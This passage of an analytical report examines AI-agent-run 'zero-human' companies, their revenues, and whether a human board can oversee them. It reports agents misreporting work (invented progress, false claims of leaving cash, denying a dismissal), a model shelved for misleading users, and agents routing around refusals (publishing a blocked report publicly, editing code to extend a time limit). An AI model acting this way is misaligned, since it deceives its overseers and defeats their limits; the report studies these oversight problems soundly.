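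Two weeks later, Megan sent Julia a Slack message about a meeting the next day, as though Julia still worked there. Julia replied that Megan had fired her. Megan denied it and asked when this had supposedly happened, and Julia sent a screenshot of the voicemail. Ratliff then turned off Megan's ability to reply on its own and told it roughly what to say in an apology.

The agents' behavior may not fully explain why Julia's internship ended. As far as Ratliff could tell, her work never reached the company, and a human manager might have ended the contract too. Ratliff wondered whether she was testing how much the agents would let pass, but he did not know. Rock-Torcivia reports that Julia felt less judged by the agents than she would have by people, and more comfortable sharing ideas with them.

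The agents' share of the failure is clearer. Megan did not notice a missed deadline, could not remember a phone call a minute later, and forgot that it had dismissed someone. Ratliff had to prompt the follow-up messages, decide on the dismissal and deal with the consequences. He had meant to stay out of the way, but within two weeks he was doing most of the managing through Megan.

### Users, investors and no revenue

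HurumoAI released Sloth Surf to the public in early November 2025. It had a couple of hundred users at first and 2,000 by the middle of the month. That growth is weak evidence that the agents could find customers, because a new season of Shell Game about HurumoAI began in between, and newspapers and websites covered the story. Many of the new users may have come to see what AI agents had made, and the app was free.

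Kyle was better at contacting investors than one might expect, but it did badly when it met them. It compiled a list of more than 100 venture capitalists who had invested in AI and emailed them. A few asked for the company's presentation and then declined. One objected that HurumoAI had no revenue. Kyle got as far as a video call with two investors. The first said he had set aside the time to meet a founder and found it disrespectful that an AI had come instead. The second asked whether Kyle was an AI and ended the call soon after hearing that it was.

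Flo Crivello, the head of Lindy, reacted in much the same way. He had asked to speak to one of his heaviest users and was indignant when an agent built on his own platform turned up. He later told Ratliff that agents were not yet ready to run an entire company, but might be in one to three years.

LinkedIn's rules also kept the agents out, and the site soon banned all of them except Kyle, whose posts about start-up life attracted more than 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department even invited Kyle to speak to more than 500 employees by video. The next day LinkedIn banned Kyle too. A better model would not have solved the problem in any of these cases, because the other side objected to dealing with an AI at all.

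At the end of the season, in January 2026, Ratliff handed his own role to an AI copy of himself, which told Kyle that the company was now staffed entirely by agents. The handover does not seem to have changed HurumoAI's business results. As of 6 May 2026, according to Rock-Torcivia, the company had some users but no investors or revenue.

### Which failures lasted

The agents in both businesses reported things that had not happened. Claudius told a Wall Street Journal journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and she went to look and found within minutes that this was false. Ash's made-up improvement to the app was harder to catch because nobody could check it just by looking. False reports are likely to do the most damage in work whose results the human rarely inspects.

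Megan lost context because she had too little information when it mattered. Her records arrived late, or she did not consult the right part of them. Claudius may have lost context for the opposite reason, as its instructions competed with a growing mass of customer messages. A larger memory would help an agent like Megan but might make things worse for one like Claudius. Paperclip keeps a job's history with the task itself, which could have helped Megan if somebody had recorded the dismissal there.

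Bohacek's more basic explanation for the trouble at HurumoAI, which he gave to Ratliff, was that the models had no sense of time, did not learn from experience, and had no settled sense of self. The agents could read a diary of past events, but the underlying model had not changed after six months. Megan's message to Julia fits this explanation well, since it mentioned a public holiday from two weeks earlier.

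Yielding to pressure is the most persistent failure in the Claude trials. Sonnet 3.7 gave in to an invented rule and Sonnet 4.5 to forged minutes, which suggests that it took a more convincing deception to fool the newer model. HurumoAI's agents also improved somewhat. After the podcast made them famous, strangers tried to get them to ignore their instructions, and Ratliff says the agents were prepared for these attempts. But they still sometimes took meetings with dubious marketers or promised to appear somewhere in person.

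Everyday trading improved most. By the end of the second phase, Claudius could usually find a product, price it above cost and complete the sale. Programming improved too. In the February 2026 Clearer Thinking interview, Ratliff said that building software with agents had begun to seem like magic, but that he had seen no comparable change in agents as employees. An agent can run its code to see whether it works and try again if it fails, but it has no such test for whether an intern has really sent her work or a board has met.

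These results come from a few trials, each run once. The agents never worked for long without a person stepping in, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. The reported costs also leave out the labor of Anthropic and Andon Labs staff, who carried the goods and filled the shelves. A shop that had to pay for that work might not have made a profit.

Outsiders also cannot see everything that shaped the agents' behaviour. Ratliff points out that Anthropic has not published the full prompts for its vending machine, and that a few words about philosophy in a prompt could start a conversation like the one about transcendence. Without the prompt, he says, outsiders cannot tell how much of an experiment is "a stage play". The same objection applies to his own company. For its launch party, he raised a setting that makes a model's output more random until his staff talked nonsense, and he was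 making a podcast that benefited when things went wrong.

The trials also used 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same mistakes. They are more useful as a list of things to test, such as whether having a CEO agent raises profit. By December Anthropic had four vending machines and could have tested this by giving a CEO to only some of them, but its profit figures combine all the locations.

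## Do companies without employees make money, and what limits them?

Most zero-human companies with public accounts appear to lose money or earn nothing. The few that report large sums earn them mainly from people who want to run such a company themselves. Almost all the figures are claims by the operators, who benefit from attention.

### What a task cost and what it earned

Zero Human Corp, which has eleven agents and a one-person board, reported after 30 days that it had spent $4,999.48 on computing, earned $207, launched seven products and completed 1,507 tasks. That works out to about $3.32 in computing costs and 14 cents in revenue per task.

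By its published totals, Zero Human Corp spent about $24 for every dollar it earned over the month, but it gives the ratio as 19, down from 121. It may have left out the first week, when it spent $1,154 and earned nothing. The remaining $3,845 is 18.6 times the $207 it earned.

Neither ratio includes the board member's time, and some of the work may pay off later. The company had more than 90 pieces of writing in search indexes and over 6,700 automatically generated web pages, and it expected these to bring in real traffic by the sixth month.

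Managing the work also cost money. *What our AI agents actually cost* breaks down the first week, when the company had eight agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founding engineer cost $261 and the head of product $255. The CEO agent cost $201, or 17 per cent of the week's budget.

To cover its first month's costs, Zero Human Corp would have had to sell 173 copies of its $29 guide or 26 of its $199 starter kits, both of which teach people to build a similar company. The company blames the shortfall on distribution, the work of getting a product in front of people who might buy it. Slow production was not the problem, because the agents had built all seven products in eight days.

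Other small operators report similar results. BrandonWio (2026) ran seven bots and took in $47 in 30 days, against $411 of overhead. The AI Daily Brief's *The Rise of the Zero Human Company* (2026) describes Kelly, a group of agents that designs, builds and tests iPhone apps. By early March, Kelly had released 19 apps and taken in about $6,000, or about $316 per app, but was not yet profitable.

### Fourteen agents and no customers

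Auto Company tested whether an anonymous company run by AI agents could earn money. According to its *781 Cycles. $0 Revenue*, the company had fourteen agents, each modelled on a well-known expert. The CEO imitated Jeff Bezos, and a critic with veto power imitated the investor Charlie Munger. After 781 cycles of work, the agents had built more than 13 products and tried more than 13 ways of reaching customers, but the company had no users and no revenue.

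The company blames identity checks. Social networks required phone numbers and an account history, app stores required a verified developer, and domain registrars required a person's identity and payment details. Auto Company's *Cycle #96* had already made the same diagnosis: "AI can build anything, but cannot be a person." If both reports describe the same run, the agents continued for another 685 cycles after identifying an obstacle they could not remove.

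Identity checks can't fully explain the low earnings, because Zero Human Corp had a person to unlock its accounts and still earned only $207. Weak demand probably mattered too. *Autonomous AI Company* is a log of what may be another run of the same fourteen-agent experiment. The agents released 19 tools, including a regex tester (for checking text-search patterns), and got three page views in nine days. Programmers can already find plenty of free tools like these, so even if a verified account had brought more visitors, they might not have bought anything.

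Auto Company also made anonymity part of its test, which most businesses have no reason to do. It concludes that the framework suits teams led by people.

Pineapple AI had a named founder, Lin, from the start. *Building A Zero-Human Company For 100 Days* (Lin, 2026) announced the experiment on 29 March and set a useful rule that the company's output must not grow in proportion to Lin's own work. If doubling the output took twice as many of Lin's hours, the agents would be little more than tools for a side business.

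After seven days, the company had five agents on Paperclip, no revenue and one new newsletter subscriber. It had used up its token allowance by the fifth day. Lin, writing as gavinpineapple, says in *Investor Update (Week 1)* that the agents gave generic advice when given broad goals, such as gaining subscribers. Lin did not trust them to post under the company's name, so the agents made plans and Lin carried them out.

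The hundred days would have ended in mid-July, but Lin does not appear to have published a final result. The first week is too short to show whether the company could make money.

### Felix Craft sells to people who want a Felix

Felix Craft had much better sales. The entrepreneur Nat Eliason gave an agent named Felix $1,000 to start a business. Felix holds the title of CEO and runs on OpenClaw, a framework for building agents. It took in $14,718 in three weeks, according to *Use OpenClaw to Build a Business That Runs Itself* (Yang, 2026).

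The Next New Thing later interviewed Felix by text and published the agent's own breakdown of its lifetime revenue:

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guide and agent personas | $76,444 | 43% |
| Felix's earnings as a seller on Claw Mart | $80,991 | 46% |
| Claw Mart's net income as a marketplace | $19,512 | 11% |
| Polylogue, another product | $470 | 0.3% |
| Total | $177,417 | 100% |

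Claw Mart sells ready-made personas and skills for AI agents. The $29 guide, *How to Hire an AI*, explains how to set up an agent. All but $470 of the revenue therefore came from products for people who wanted their own agents, or from the marketplace that sells those products.

An agent's report about its own business is weak evidence, as HurumoAI's invented progress reports showed. But Felix's revenue has some outside support, because TrustMRR's *Felix Craft*, a page on a site that ranks start-ups by revenue, draws on data from the payment company Stripe. On 20 October, the page listed one active subscription. That fits a business that sells guides and personas, which people usually buy once, but it means Felix has to keep finding new buyers.

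According to OpenClaw Report, Felix built the guide's website, connected the payment system and put the guide on sale while Eliason slept. The same article discusses a more widely shared claim, that Felix made $300,000 in one month. Trends.vc's *Zero-Human Companies* repeats that figure and puts operating costs at $1,500 a month.

A month of $300,000 is hard to reconcile with Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason's OpenClaw earned $177,417*, which gives nearly $200,000 for about two months. The larger figure may refer to a later month, or it may include income that the smaller one leaves out, such as payments in the cryptocurrency ether. The second explanation seems somewhat likelier, because OpenClaw Report puts sales of the guide at about $41,000, the same amount The AI Daily Brief gave in early March, when Felix's total for 30 days was about $78,000.

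### What Polsia's run rate means

Ben Broca, also known as Ben Cera, has reported much larger figures for Polsia, his service for running autonomous companies. He claimed a run rate of $1.5 million in early March and, according to Fortune (2026), $4.5 million later that month. Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* gives a figure equivalent to $6 million a year. By the time of Mixergy's *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, he was claiming $10 million.

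A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so Polsia could quote $10 million after a single month with about $833,000 in revenue, regardless of its revenue in the other eleven. GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation* reports that investors put $30 million into Polsia, but that money is not revenue from customers.

Some of the revenue may not last. Broca says in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that about half of customers leave in the first month, and that many of those had signed up only to look around. He also says some of the revenue, such as payments for domain names, does not recur.

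The hostile, pseudonymous critic NotOnKetamine alleges in *$30M for AISLOP* that only $4.6 million of the $10 million is recurring, that 48 per cent of customers leave each month, and that 94 per cent of the companies on Polsia are dead. The critic claims to have used Polsia's public data. The figure for departures is close to Broca's own, but the others remain allegations.

If the $4.6 million is right, subscribers are paying about $383,000 a month. If 48 per cent of them left every month and nobody replaced them, Polsia would collect only about $800,000 over a year. The real figure would probably be higher, because customers who stay past the first month are less likely to be just trying the service. Still, Polsia would need many new customers to keep its revenue steady.

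Polsia's revenue also comes from selling tools for running a zero-human company. According to The AI Daily Brief, it charges a subscription of $49 a month, which Broca says barely covers his costs. He expects the real business to be a 20 per cent share of what his customers' companies earn. A customer's company would need $245 in monthly sales for that share to match the subscription. Polsia could grow for some time without any of those companies making a profit, as long as people kept signing up to try.

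### Who chooses the cases that become public

Trends.vc raises the objection that people hear only from the survivors, and that for every Felix there are hundreds of failed experiments. It answers that online shops and mobile apps once had the same problem, and that the success rate should rise as tools improve. It cites Paperclip's rapid improvement as evidence, but better software doesn't establish a higher success rate. To show that, someone would have to count both the companies started and the ones that did well.

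Operators decide which figures to release, and newsletters and podcasts pick the cases their audiences will find interesting. Sites that rank companies by revenue list those with revenue most prominently. The published failures are also a selected group. Zero Human Corp announced its losses in a newsletter that also advertised its guide and starter kit, and Auto Company's post-mortem promotes its free framework. An operator who lost $500 and had nothing to promote had little reason to write about it.

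The companies with the best figures also had an audience or contacts that others may lack. Felix's account on X had 20,800 followers by October, and Broca had worked at CloudKitchens under Travis Kalanick, co-founder of Uber. Someone using the same agents without these advantages would probably sell less.

### Skyfall buys companies that already have customers

Skyfall AI avoids part of this problem by buying existing businesses. In July 2026, it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software company and try to double that company's revenue within six months. Humans would only sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems and bank accounts, and file tax and regulatory papers. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations.

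The plan was ambitious given Skyfall's own research. In late 2025, the company built a simulated amusement park and found that human players ran it several times better than the leading language-model agents, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Skyfall therefore built Steve, a group of agents that tests possible decisions on a coded model of the business before acting. For example, Steve might compare a cheap advertising campaign that attracts many visitors with a narrower one that attracts likely buyers.

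By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three businesses. Stanciuc reports that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, another's revenue was 3 per cent lower than at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI describes the second more favourably, saying its revenue had stabilised after five years of decline.

The first business has more than doubled its revenue, as Skyfall hoped, but it is too early to call the experiment a success. Skyfall had run it on Steve for only a little over two months and says the growth took place "over the last quarter". If that means three months, some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall also did not disclose the starting revenue alongside the percentage. Growth of 127.7 per cent would turn $1,000 a month into $2,277, or $50,000 into almost $114,000. In either case, the business could still be unprofitable if the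 extra sales came from expensive advertising.

People also have a larger role than in the July plan. A human owner now sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Skyfall's software checks each action against the owner's rules. It can, for example, issue refunds of up to $30 by itself but hold larger ones for approval. Skyfall's technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, had already said in Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* that people should always remain accountable to some extent.

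Skyfall plans to spend another $2 million on five more start-ups. Eight businesses would be a much better test than one if Skyfall reports on all of them, including any it closes. It has promised public dashboards with the businesses' names withheld.

### The economic case for automated firms

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that the great advantage of AI workers is that they are digital. Unlike a human engineer, an AI engineer could be copied, along with everything it had learned, as many times as the firm had computers to run it. The firm could also copy a whole team that worked well together. Patel is writing about future systems as capable as skilled people, so the troubles of today's agents do not refute his argument.

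Some of these advantages already exist in a weaker form. Lin had five agents within a week, without advertising a job or waiting out anyone's notice period. But Lin found that instant hiring also removed a useful step. Employers often work out what a job requires while interviewing candidates, whereas Lin hired specialists first and then discovered that their duties were unclear.

Low fixed costs are easier to demonstrate. If Zero Human Corp had employed eleven people at $5,000 a month each, it would have paid $55,000 in wages, about eleven times what it spent on computing. The agents did not do the work of eleven good employees, but a founder with $55,000 could afford eleven such attempts instead of one. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed with a probability of 43 per cent (1 − 0.95¹¹).

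The AI Daily Brief finds this argument compelling, since many start-ups fail because the idea was wrong, and cheap attempts let people test more ideas. But everyone else can make cheap attempts too. If many similar products cut each attempt's chance of success to 1 per cent, eleven attempts would give only about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Rivals can copy the company too

Whatever makes a company easy for its owner to copy tends to make it easy for competitors to copy too. Trends.vc notes the objection that anyone with access to the same models could clone a zero-human company overnight. It replies that although the models are commodities, the configurations are harder to copy because putting expertise into agents' roles and instructions takes months.

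Two of the companies above undermine this reply. Zero Human Corp sells its eleven role templates and four operating playbooks for $199, and Auto Company gives away fourteen agents, 36 skills and six workflows. These sets may not be worth copying, since neither has proved profitable, but a profitable one would be a more attractive target, and competitors could often work out much of it from the product. Trends.vc makes a stronger point about customer relationships, because competitors can't get those by downloading files.

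Copying lowers prices. Suppose a note-taking app costs $5,000 a month to run plus $2 for each customer. At $10 a month, it breaks even with 625 customers ($5,000 ÷ $8). If rivals build similar apps and drive the price down to $3, it needs 5,000 customers to break even ($5,000 ÷ $1). Agents have made the app cheap to produce, but most of the benefit has gone to customers through lower prices.

An automated company could still earn a lasting profit if, for example, it had data that nobody else holds or customers who find switching troublesome. But those advantages don't come from having no employees.

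### What remains scarce

Even with agents, customers' attention is still scarce. The AI Daily Brief asks how a person who might like 50 of the 1,500 companies then active on Polsia would find them. Agents can write more advertisements, but these advertisements compete for the same readers, and each new one may make the others less effective.

Some sales also depend on a person. Swan AI, a start-up with three founders, reached this limit at about 50 customers. Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR* reports that agents handled 70 per cent of customer interactions, but the founders still took every sales call. Demand reached 267 product demonstrations a week, more than two founders could handle. About one call in five led to a sale, so turning callers away lost the company revenue.

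Instead of hiring salespeople, Swan rebuilt its sales process in seven days so that more customers could sign up by themselves. This makes sense for software a buyer can try in an afternoon. It would suit a large contract less well, since the buyer may want to question someone and know who will fix the problem if the software fails. HurumoAI's investors wanted a human founder for much the same reason.

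Trust is harder to build when automated companies are easy to start in bulk. Broca acknowledged to Mixergy that people had "weaponized" Polsia. If people use such a service to send fraudulent offers, customers and email providers may become suspicious of its honest users too. A company with a known owner who accepts liability for mistakes then has an advantage that competitors can't overcome with cheaper agents. Fathom AI, which has three people as well as its agents, can offer customers that accountability.

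### Bigger firms or more contracts?

Even if cheap agents do useful work, they might not lead to large automated firms. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, learn the price and agree a contract. A firm avoids some of these costs by employing people and telling them what to do, but managing them has its own costs. The firm grows until handling one more piece of work internally costs as much as buying it outside.

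Zero Human Corp's graphic designer, an agent, cost $72 in the first week. Suppose an outside supplier charged $50 for the same images, but finding the supplier, agreeing terms and checking the results cost another $40. The company should keep its own designer, because buying the images would cost $90. If agents cut those extra costs to $5, it should buy the images for $55. If the same happened with research, coding and customer support, the company with eleven agents might shrink to an owner, a brand and a list of suppliers.

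Agents could also make internal management cheaper, which would tend to make firms larger. Coase recognised that an invention such as the telephone can lower both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. Patel's copied managers would favour large firms, whereas agents that could reliably find and check suppliers would favour buying on the market.

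Agents do not yet do either job reliably enough to settle the question. An outside supplier's agent could invent progress, as HurumoAI's did, and would have more reason to hide it. Checking its work might therefore remain expensive even if contracts cost almost nothing to write. Within a firm, the owner can at least inspect the agents' records.

### What would separate these views

The most useful evidence would come from tracking every company started on a service in a given month, including those that closed. Polsia could publish the sales, token spending and advertising spending of all the companies its customers created in March 2026, and publish the same figures again a year later. If many were profitable after paying for their owners' time, the case for automated firms would be much stronger, especially if they sold to people with no interest in building agents themselves.

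Prices would help show whether an automated company has a lasting advantage or a brief lead. If agents make accounting software much cheaper to produce and its price falls by a similar amount, competition is forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers. If costs fall but prices hold, and the same automated companies keep their customers for several years, they have something rivals can't easily copy.

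The relevant figure for Coase's question is how much a company spends on its own agents compared with outside suppliers. Patel's argument implies that successful companies will copy their own teams and do more of the work themselves. If contracting costs fall faster than management costs, successful companies would instead keep few agents and buy most of their work from others.

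## Can a human board keep up with what the agents do?

A board that can stop any agent still has to know when to stop one. Oversight of a zero-human company works only if the board learns what matters, has the time and skill to judge it, and can still change the outcome. A one-person board can fail at any of these even if the software works as advertised.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, give a similar list, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests coding agents. The person in charge needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and a chance to intervene in time. They find that builders have concentrated on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Paperclip fits this description fairly well, since its board has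 many ways to intervene but has to work out for itself when to use them.

### Reports written by the agents under review

Most of what the board knows comes from the agents. An engineer agent closes a task and leaves a comment about what it did, the CTO agent summarizes several of these comments, and the board reads the summary. This system would not have caught HurumoAI's invented progress reports.

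A summary can mislead by omission even when everything in it is true. ClickUp, a software company with 1,300 employees, has about 3,000 internal agents. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Zeb Evans, no longer checks email, company chat or project dashboards. An agent reads them, decides what he needs to know and sends him a digest. This must save him hours, but he can't tell from the digest what the agent left out. Another ClickUp agent, which organises webinars, once treated the confirmation of a moderator as an emergency and called in human colleagues, because its owner had told it the matter was important. Her colleagues noticed the mistake at once, but they might not have heard about a real emergency that the agent had ranked as routine.

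Some models may also be inclined to mislead. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more powerful version of the model behind its Dots agents. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. Because the model was never released, we can't tell from this how often agents already in use mislead users, but it suggests that a board can't count on more capable models to write more honest reports.

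Logs are better evidence than summaries, but only if someone reads them. In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A company that finished 150 tasks a day with logs of that length would produce 75 hours of reading daily.

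Checking only the result is much quicker, but it can miss a bad method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A CMO agent could make the same kind of mistake by multiplying one day's sign-ups by thirty to get a monthly figure, which might be right one month and badly wrong the next.

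### Twelve and a half hours of review

If the agents finish 150 tasks a day, about three times Zero Human Corp's average, checking them all at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours, so the board can realistically check only some of them. Suppose 10 per cent of the tasks are faulty, which is not a measured rate. A board that checks 20 tasks at random would spend 100 minutes and review two of the day's 15 faulty tasks on average. If it recognises 80 per cent of the faulty tasks it reviews, it would catch an average of 1.6 of the 15.

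Five minutes is also too short for some work. Viktor Farcic, the engineer who objected to the name "zero-human", told DevOps Paradox that he can review about five software features a night. Each takes him roughly an hour, half to check whether it works and half to correct its course. His agents could do a thousand things overnight, but finished work already sits for days because he hasn't had time to review it. To review a hundred features a day, he would need nineteen more people. A board that checked five of the 150 tasks as thoroughly as Farcic does, and spotted 80 per cent of the faults in them, would catch two faulty tasks every five days.

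The board can prevent much larger losses in the same 100 minutes by reviewing the riskiest tasks. Suppose 20 of the 150 tasks involve payments, customers or publication, and a fault in one of these costs $500, while a fault in any other task costs $10. If faults are equally common in both groups, the company can expect two serious faults and 13 minor ones a day, costing $1,130 in total. Checking 20 tasks at random prevents about $120 of that. If the board checks the 20 risky tasks instead, it still catches only 1.6 faults on average, but all of them are serious, so it prevents $800 in losses.

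The improvement depends on sorting the tasks correctly. If half of the risky tasks are hidden among the ordinary ones, the board's 20 checks will cover ten of each kind and prevent about $408. An agent's opinion of a task's importance is a poor basis for sorting, as the webinar agent showed. It is safer to sort by something the agent can't easily get wrong, such as whether the task needs the payment card or the company's email password.

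A one-person board also has to be able to judge everything the agents produce, from database code to advertising claims and supplier contracts. In Anthropic's shop, an employee happened to know that the onion contract was illegal, but a person running a company alone has no colleagues who might spot such a problem.

A board may also lose the skills it has. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate,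 whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, and some of the studies it cites are about rather different activities, such as colonoscopy and writing essays with a chatbot.

The worry seems most serious for founders who never had the skill. Someone who has shipped software for ten years will probably recognise a bad design for some time after giving up programming, but someone whose agents wrote all the code from the first day may never learn to.

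### What people do with approval requests

A board that works through a queue of requests may spot far fewer than the assumed 80 per cent of the faults it sees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

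If those rates held for a board, it could catch more faults by checking fewer tasks. A board that clicked through all 150 tasks, catching 17 per cent of the faults in the first 50 and 5 per cent in the rest, would find 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35 of the 15 faults. It would find 1.6 by looking properly at 20 tasks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, each extra request past a certain number makes the reviewer less reliable on all of them, so a system that refers more actions to a human can end up less safe. This result doesn't come from observing people, but Anthropic's testers behaved much as the model assumes.

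Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, because it was about to replace most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers also were not risking projects of their own. A founder whose customer records were at risk would presumably be more careful.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which could reflect carelessness or could be the right rate if 97 per cent of the requests are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which is stronger evidence of carelessness. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, either because they pay more attention to plans than to single commands or because plans more often need changing, and quite possibly for both reasons.

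People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 per cent. They refused about 60 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The tasks and prompts were different, so neither figure establishes a normal human rate. But a reviewer who allows two in five overreaching actions is still a weak safeguard.

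Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Similarly, a hiring request in Paperclip shows the board the new agent's title, duties and $50 budget, but not what the agent will do.

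In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. The study warns against software that learns what to allow from past approvals, because those approvals might reflect the user's fatigue. A board that has approved thirty hires in a row should likewise be wary of concluding that the next one needs no approval.

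Experienced users let agents run without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

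This is the best evidence that a person can oversee agents by exception, but it has gaps. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone. Some interruptions also aren't really oversight, since in 17 per cent of cases the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. More importantly, a programmer who interrupts an agent is usually sitting in front of it, while agents in a zero-human company can start and finish work when the board is asleep.

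### Too late to change the outcome

If an agent sends every customer a misleading email on Monday and the board learns of it on Friday, the board can apologise but can't recall the email. Irreversible actions like this seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, a board would have to approve about 80 of every 10,000 actions in advance, which is feasible. But nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where it is often possible to restore an earlier version. A company that finds its customers by email would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

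Reversible mistakes also become harder to fix if they last. Suppose an engineer agent chooses a bad format for storing customers' notes. On Monday, the board could have it changed in an hour. By Friday, three other agents may have written code that depends on the format, and customers may have saved thousands of notes in it.

Even when a board refuses a request in time, the agent may try to get around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. According to Passi and Singh, when experiments run by an earlier system, Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", went over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code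 to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A board that turns down a $20 hosting plan should therefore say whether it objects to that plan or to any spending on hosting.

### Limits that work while the board is asleep

Limits that the agents can't change are the most dependable remedy, because they don't rely on anyone paying attention. A prepaid card, for example, caps what the agents can spend through it. ClickUp similarly prevents its agents from deleting anything or putting new code into the live product.

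With such limits, people have to do some legitimate work themselves. Somebody at ClickUp has to delete files and release code, and the owner of a small company has to top up the card. If every useful action ends up needing a human, the limits bring back the bottleneck that the agents were meant to remove. It therefore makes sense to set limits at the largest loss the owner can accept and leave the agents free below that.

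Approval gates need to be few and well chosen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approval of single actions is already under strain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out and flagging irreversible actions. It also cites work at Google DeepMind on how an attacker could wear down a reviewer with requests, or give a harmful action a harmless-looking summary. A board is more likely to notice a sudden flood of requests if it normally receives five a day than if it receives five hundred.

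With fewer gates, more of the agents' work goes ahead without review, so it matters a lot which actions the gates cover, and owners may not be good at choosing them. In the experiment on overreach, some participants wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do alone. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. Only 16 of them wrote rules, and the margin of error runs from 10 to 40 points, but the study reports a similar main result after adding more participants. A board could start with stricter rules than it thinks it needs, then review a week of the agents' actions and relax any rules that stopped only harmless work.

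### Records the agents did not write

Bank statements and payment records are the easiest way to check agents' reports. If the CEO agent reports $2,000 in sales and the payment company's records show $200, the board can tell within two minutes, without opening a log, that something is wrong. The board has to sign in to the account itself, though, because a statement fetched by an agent is just another agent's report.

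A scientist in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed used a similar shortcut to check an agent's classification of a walking fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate, so he could see at a glance whether the data still made sense. But he said the plot might not reveal an error in which the agent mixed up two programming languages' ways of counting and shifted every label by one video frame. Outside records can also miss problems. A bank statement can expose invented sales, but not a sale that the company made by deceiving the customer, and it may arrive weeks after the event.

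Random audits can reveal problems that the board would miss in risk-based reviews and bank statements. The board might pick 20 finished tasks a week and compare the agents' comments with the full logs. If 10 per cent of tasks are faulty and the board has an 80 per cent chance of spotting each fault in its sample, it has a 19 per cent chance of finding nothing in a given week (0.92²⁰). Over four weeks, that chance falls to about one in 800, so the board would soon learn that it had a problem, even though it would miss most of the individual faults. At half an hour per log, however, the audits would take ten hours a week.

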